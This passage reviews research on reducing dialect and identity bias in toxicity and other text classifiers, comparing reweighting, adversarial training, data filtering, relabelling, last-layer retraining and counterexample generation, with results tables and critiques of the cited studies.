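Mozafari and colleagues acknowledge that substantial racial bias remained after weighting, since every ratio was still above 1. They offer two explanations. The weights cover only phrases in the training tweets, so they cannot correct for words and constructions that appear only in the dialect tweets. BERT's knowledge from pretraining may also be a source of bias, a possibility they leave for future work. They also think the weights should address gender bias in the Waseem tweets, and they suggest applying the weights inside BERT's attention calculation instead of the loss.

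Other research supports their view that particular words cause many of the flags. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained BERT to check an earlier finding that swear words affect how classifiers treat text in African American English. They broadly confirmed it, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, points out that methods like reweighting assume the same text deserves the same label whoever wrote it, although a word may be acceptable from a Black speaker and abusive from someone else. Reweighting can make such a word weaker evidence of abuse, but it gives the classifier no information about the speaker. The survey also notes that Mozafari and colleagues weighted tweets to balance the whole vocabulary but evaluated only racial bias. Their results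 therefore do not show whether the weights helped or harmed people who mention a religion or a sexual orientation.

### Later tests

The experiments by Okpala and colleagues are the closest to a replication, but they cover only the unweighted classifier. Their rates for offensive language were almost the same as in the original study. Their rates for hate were 1.8% and 1.4%, much lower than the original 5.8% and 2.6%, and neither of their Waseem classifiers came near a tenfold ratio for racism.

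They used adversarial training, as Xia and colleagues had done, instead of weights. They gave the adversary dialect labels and features from AAEBERT, a version of BERT they had trained further on about 1.3 million AAE-aligned tweets. The table compares the two methods on the offensive class of the Davidson data.

| Source | Model and training | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Difference (points) | Ratio |
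|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues | BERT, ordinary | 36.0% | 14.3% | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| | BERT, weighted | 19.3% | 10.6% | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Okpala and colleagues | BERT, ordinary | 35.7% | 13.9% | 21.8 | 2.6 |
| | BERT, adversarial | 49.8% | 31.6% | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| | BERTweet, ordinary | 47.6% | 17.9% | 29.7 | 2.7 |
| | BERTweet, adversarial | 74.4% | 68.2% | 6.2 | 1.1 |

Okpala and colleagues call adversarial training effective because the ratios moved towards 1. But BERTweet's ratio improved because the average probability of "offensive" rose to about 70% in both populations. The weighted BERT has a worse ratio than the adversarial one but much lower rates for both populations, so it is more useful if most of these tweets are harmless.

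*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) likewise cites the weights as a more complex mechanism and tests simpler techniques. No one seems to have published a rerun of the weighted classifier, on these dialect tweets or any others. There is some reason for caution, because *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that other automatic remedies did not consistently narrow the gap in flag rates between tweets by African American and white authors.

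## Do the gains survive on other data? Comparisons of methods

Debiasing methods are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own network, data and settings. In 2021, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* applied several of these methods to the same tweets. The researchers left testing Mozafari and colleagues' weights for future work, but they tested related methods, first on held-out tweets and then on tweets from another source.

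### Debiased training and filtering on Founta's tweets

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on Founta's tweets. They excluded spam, which left 86,000 tweets, and combined the hateful and abusive ones into one toxic class. They trained some classifiers alongside a bias-only model, using the variant of product of experts where the network learns how much weight to give that model. One bias-only model counted swear words, a second also counted slurs and identity terms, and a third used only a tweet's estimated dialect.

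The other approach, filtering, is a crude form of weighting in which every tweet has a weight of 0 or 1. The researchers kept a third of the training tweets, with the same mix of labels. One filter, AFLite, drops tweets that simple linear classifiers can label correctly. Another, DataMaps, tracks the probability that a network gives each tweet's correct label during training. A tweet is "easy" if that probability stays high, "hard" if it stays low, and "ambiguous" if it varies a lot.

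The last three columns of the table give false positive rates for harmless tweets of each kind.

| Training | F1, toxic | With identity terms | With swear words | AAE-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Bias-only model, swear words | 85.6% | 14.0% | 43.7% | – |
| Bias-only model, all listed words | 86.9% | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
| Bias-only model, dialect | 92.3% | – | – | 16.1% |
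| Random third | 92.2% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite | 91.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5% | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| Hard third | 92.6% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| Easy third | 91.9% | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |

The first two bias-only models removed about a third of the false positives on swear words but lowered F1 by five to seven points. They did not help with identity terms. For slurs, the second model reduced the false positive rate from 85.7% to 71.4%. These rates are consistent with a test set containing only 14 harmless tweets with slurs, so the improvement would be two tweets.

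Training on the hard tweets preserved F1 and reduced false positives on identity terms. Swear words correlated more strongly with the toxic label in the easy tweets (0.77) than in the full data (0.67) or the hard tweets (0.58). Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the easy tweets still made the fewest false positives on swear words of any classifier trained on filtered data. Weakening an association in the training data therefore did not reliably weaken the classifier's use of it, although reweighting is based on the assumption that it will.

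The researchers also tested the classifiers on a challenge set of 3,000 handwritten sentences. The toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", rarely contain swear words. The classifiers trained with bias-only models did better than the ordinary one, but those trained on filtered data did not. All of them missed much of the abuse.

### Tweets by authors of known race

To test on other data, the researchers sampled 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers compared flag rates and assumed that all groups write toxic tweets equally often.

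| Training | African American authors | White authors | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Bias-only model, dialect | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Random third | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AFLite | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Hard third | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Relabelled data | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Training on hard tweets reduced dialect bias the most on Founta's data, but on this data the difference between the two groups of authors hardly changed and the ratio rose. Training on a random third of the tweets did slightly better, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

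### Why relabelling did better

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that corrected labels instead of reducing the influence of examples. The experiment assumed that a tweet in AAE and its translation into White-aligned English should have the same label.

1. The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data.
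2. They ran two classifiers on the translations, one trained on the original tweets and the other on translated ones.
3. If either classifier judged the translation of a toxic tweet harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets.
4. They trained a new classifier on the corrected data.

For example, GPT-3 translated "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" as "Retweet if you like this!", and the label changed from toxic to non-toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

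The new classifier wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE-aligned tweets in Founta's test set, fewer than any other classifier, and its F1 was 91.6%. The association between dialect and label cannot fully explain this, because it was stronger in the relabelled data (a correlation of 0.35) than in the hard subset (0.29). Wrong labels are a likelier explanation, because keeping only the hard tweets, like upweighting hard examples, gives mislabelled ones more influence.

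Relabelling also made toxic labels rarer, which could have lowered every flag rate. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, a stricter threshold that flagged 10.6% of tweets by African American authors would have flagged about 5.9% of those by white authors. The actual rate for white authors was 6.9%, so relabelling seems to have done more than move the threshold. The evidence is still weak, because the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% is about 22 tweets if African Americans wrote the same share of the sampled tweets as they made up of the survey.

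The researchers warn against using this procedure in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and may add toxic language to its translations. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the tweets. Debiasing also failed when they tried the remedies on the Davidson tweets, which they attribute to the keyword search used to collect them. Mozafari and colleagues, however, had their clearest success on those same tweets.

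### Giving both dialects the same mix of labels

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* is a December 2020 report that appeared online in 2025. It tested two forms of adversarial training on Founta's tweets, using all four original labels: normal, spam, abusive and hateful. Each of its two training sets had equal numbers of AAE-aligned and White-aligned tweets. In one set, the AAE-aligned tweets were more often labeled abusive, as in the full collection. For the other, the researchers selected White-aligned tweets so that both dialects had the same mix of labels.

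On the first set, adversarial training had little or no effect on the gap in false positives. On the second, ordinary training left about the same gap as before, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. Adversarial training then narrowed the gap, but partly because the classifiers wrongly flagged more White-aligned tweets. The improvement disappeared when the researchers merged the four labels into two.

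Group weights aim for the same balance as the second training set, so this is evidence that balance alone may not be enough. Balancing did narrow the dialect gap in Han and colleagues' sentiment task. The results may differ because matching label proportions does not correct wrong labels.

### A comparison with different winners on two tasks

*UNMASK* (August 2026) compares methods more broadly, across two networks and two tasks. Its cues are executable rules, so software can group the training examples, and the remedies need no human group labels.

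One method in the comparison adds group weights to a product of experts, so that examples from rare combinations of label and cue count more. Another, LEACE, erases the directions in a network's features that carry the cues. The table gives averages over three training runs. The MultiNLI and CivilComments columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Training | MultiNLI, BERT | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
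|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 37.9% | – | – | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network on balanced groups | 68.6% | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts, group weights | 73.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
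| LEACE | 35.2% | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |

On HANS, the product of experts with group weights did best, raising BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1. RoBERTa started from a much higher score, so it had less room to improve. The group-weighted version's lead over the plain product of experts is too small to mean much, since BERT's scores had a standard deviation of more than four points across runs. SCER was at a disadvantage because on this task it used only negation as its cue, while HANS tests for word overlap.

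*UNMASK*'s averages imply that, on the half of HANS where the hypothesis follows from the premise, the winning BERT classifier was about 93% accurate and the Just Train Twice version about 85%. This contradicts the paper's statement that every method except LEACE kept accuracy above 97% on that half. On the other half, accuracy still rose from 10% to 55% for pairs where the hypothesis repeats the premise's words in a different order.

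The gain did not carry over to another labelled corpus. On SNLI, BERT scored 80.1% with ordinary training and 80.0% with the winning method. SNLI has some of the same cues as MultiNLI, so a classifier that uses them loses little there. The researchers also tested the networks on sorting news articles by topic, a task the networks had not been trained for. Most debiasing methods slightly lowered accuracy, but Just Train Twice raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.0 points and lowered BERT's by 12.6.

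### Why the ranking reversed

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining gave the highest worst-group accuracy with both networks, and the method that did best on HANS did worse than every other remedy. The type of test does not explain the change in ranking. MultiNLI was also scored by worst-group accuracy, and there BERT scored 24 points lower with last-layer retraining than with ordinary training, though the worst group had only 87 pairs.

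*UNMASK* attributes the reversal to differences in the cues. In inference data, the cues are grammatical patterns spread over three labels, and a new last layer on fixed features is too simple to correct for them. In CivilComments, mentions of identities mostly point towards one label, and the network's features already separate toxic from harmless comments well. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that on CivilComments, refitting the last layer did about as well as training the whole network on data with the same balance.

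The details of the procedure may also have mattered. *UNMASK* refitted the last layer on examples from the training data, while Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out data work better. Refitting was also unstable with BERT, whose accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% over three runs with Kirichenko and colleagues' exact settings. RoBERTa's accuracy hardly varied.

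A method's good score on one task doesn't reliably show that it is the best choice for another. A developer who picked the top-ranked method on HANS would have chosen one of the weakest for toxicity.

### Single words compared with rules

*UNMASK* tested whether its elaborate search for cues was worthwhile by retraining BERT's last layer on CivilComments with groups from simpler sources. One of these sources was the ten single words most strongly linked to a label by pointwise mutual information.

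| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 1.3 | 92.6% |
| Single words | 64.8% | 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Single words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% | 0.9 | 90.5% |
| Language model's suggestions, untested | 65.1% | 4.2 | 89.7% |
| *UNMASK* rules | 71.8% | 1.9 | 91.0% |

The ten single words were all insults and covered none of the eight identities in the benchmark. The rules covered all of them except male and female. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the rules seem an adequate substitute on this dataset.

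But the tested single words gained 9.2 points, compared with 12.9 for the rules, so much of the improvement may have little to do with identities. Balancing any set of groups also equalizes the numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which helps here because ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments about Christians. Retraining on data balanced only by label would show how much of the gain comes from equalizing those numbers.

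With a product of experts, the simpler sources did better than the rules on worst-group accuracy, which was 69.3% with the single words and 66.0% with the rules. Compared with the average of the three simpler sources, the rules made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about each of them, by up to 5.9 points. Average accuracy over the 16 groups barely differed. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the single words because the worst groups were toxic ones. A website that mainly wants to avoid flagging harmless comments about minorities as toxic might prefer the rules.

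On inference data, a product of experts scored 63.8% on HANS with the rules and about 60.5% with each of the simpler sources. The advantage of the rules is uncertain because the researchers ran each simpler version only once, and one of the three runs with the rules scored 37.4% on the pairs with reordered words, below all of the simpler versions.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained the last layer of a film review classifier to rely less on words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are legitimate evidence of a review's sentiment. Accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, but accuracy on tweets fell from 79.0% to 75.3%. This was a single run, and accuracy on another set of film reviews rose by about one percentage point.

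### Writing new counterexamples

If the training data contain no counterexamples to weight, researchers can add some. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write them.

1. They train several classifiers and find the words that each one relies on most. Words important to a majority count as "principal", meaning that they determine the label. Words important to only a minority count as spurious.
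2. A language model breaks each text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.
3. It changes the statements with principal words to fit a different label and keeps those with spurious words. The procedure also swaps gendered words, and shuffles or deletes some of the remaining statements.
4. The language model turns the statements back into a text, which joins the training data with its new label.

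In one example, the premise describes a woman on a cellphone in front of blue railings by the ocean. The hypothesis is that she is telling her boyfriend about plans for the night, which makes the pair neutral. In the new pair, the premise describes a man in front of the railings, and the hypothesis is that he is in a new car, which makes the pair a contradiction.

The majority vote works poorly when a spurious cue is strong. If most toxicity classifiers rely on the word "gay", the method will treat it as principal and change it, even though a counterexample would have to keep it. Developers can add such words to the spurious list by hand, but only if they already know about them.

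Jin and colleagues tested BERT on reviews and sentence pairs that people had edited to reverse the label. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2% on the film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% on the sentence pairs. An earlier automatic rewriting method, AutoCAD, scored 86.1% and 75.6%, so most of the gain came from adding counterexamples, whichever method produced them. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs also rose from 82.4% to 91.1%, or to 89.8% with AutoCAD. Reweighting and bias-only models had lowered accuracy on such pairs or left it about the same, so gains this large need replication.

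The evidence on other collections is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues report that the AUC of a classifier trained on film reviews rose from 63.2% to 83.2% on SST-2, another set of reviews, and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. These figures may not measure sentiment classification. In *UNMASK*, an ordinary BERT trained on the same film reviews labelled 87.8% of the SST-2 texts and 91.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC near 60%. A second reason for doubt is that the figure for one competing method comes from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar texts.

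Jin and colleagues argue that reweighting can create new biases by overemphasising irrelevant features, but their main comparison includes no reweighting method and no hate speech. The problem that made GPT-3's translations unreliable would also affect new counterexamples that a language model writes for a dialect.

### Large language models as classifiers

Developers can now classify text with a large language model without fine-tuning the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether dialect affects how six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, judge sentiment. The researchers had another language model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English and back. If a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label but the standard version a different one, dialect is a likely reason.

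When Gemma-3, the most consistent model, gave a tweet's two AAE versions the same label, it gave the Standard American English version a different one 13% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the least consistent, the figure was 48%, which probably overstates the effect of dialect. Llama gave all three versions the same label for only 28% of tweets, so it often labeled even the two AAE versions differently. Comparing its labels for two Standard American English versions would show how much they vary when the dialect stays the same. These percentages also don't show which label was right, or whether the AAE versions got more negative labels.

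The researchers reduced the inconsistency by steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs. They computed the numbers from the average difference between the activations for AAE and standard versions of the same texts. Steering raised agreement between the two versions by 4 to 14 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for a light form of fine-tuning. With steering, agreement for Phi-4 rose from 74% to 86%.

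These results concern sentiment, and a model that classifies sentiment inconsistently is not necessarily biased when it classifies toxicity. Still, they show that pretraining a model on far more text than BERT was trained on does not make its classifications independent of dialect.

### Ratings and word probabilities

Other recent studies have models judge the dialect's users or their writing rather than detect abuse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated AAE tweets more negatively, and the gap widened when both versions appeared together. Naming the dialect widened it further. It had the opposite effect on people in Sap and colleagues' experiment, where workers who were told the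 dialect considered fewer AAE-aligned tweets offensive.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. A fix for one way of rating tweets can therefore fail with another, even when the tweets are the same. This matters for moderation, where a system may score each post separately or rank posts for human review.

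Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probabilities that ten models assigned to adjectives describing a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after a sentence in AAE than after its standard equivalent. This effect was only modestly larger than that of an irrelevant change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Some opposites also became more probable together, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate. These results are weak evidence of a coherent stereotype and provide little information about how the models would classify a comment.

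### Reward models and reweighting

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards answers that people prefer. A dialect bias in the scores could affect everything the language model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites *Rejected Dialects* (Mire and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that reward models also favor Standard American English.

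*UNMASK* searched for cues in RewardBench2, a set of answers that people have chosen or rejected. In one part, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was strongly linked to preferred answers. The researchers did not test any reward model on these cues, so the results show only what such a model could learn from the data. Some links may also be legitimate. For example, apologies were common among preferred answers in the safety part, where refusing a request is often right.

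Example weights act through a training loss, so they can't help when a developer only prompts a model. They can help with fine-tuning, as in *STaR-DRO*, although its groups were message categories rather than dialects. The dialect studies above used steering or fine-tuning on paired texts. Weights could also be used to train a reward model, because its usual loss is a sum over pairs of answers. The counterexamples would be pairs in which people preferred the answer that the cue counts against, such as a pair where they chose a good answer in AAE over a worse one in Standard American English.
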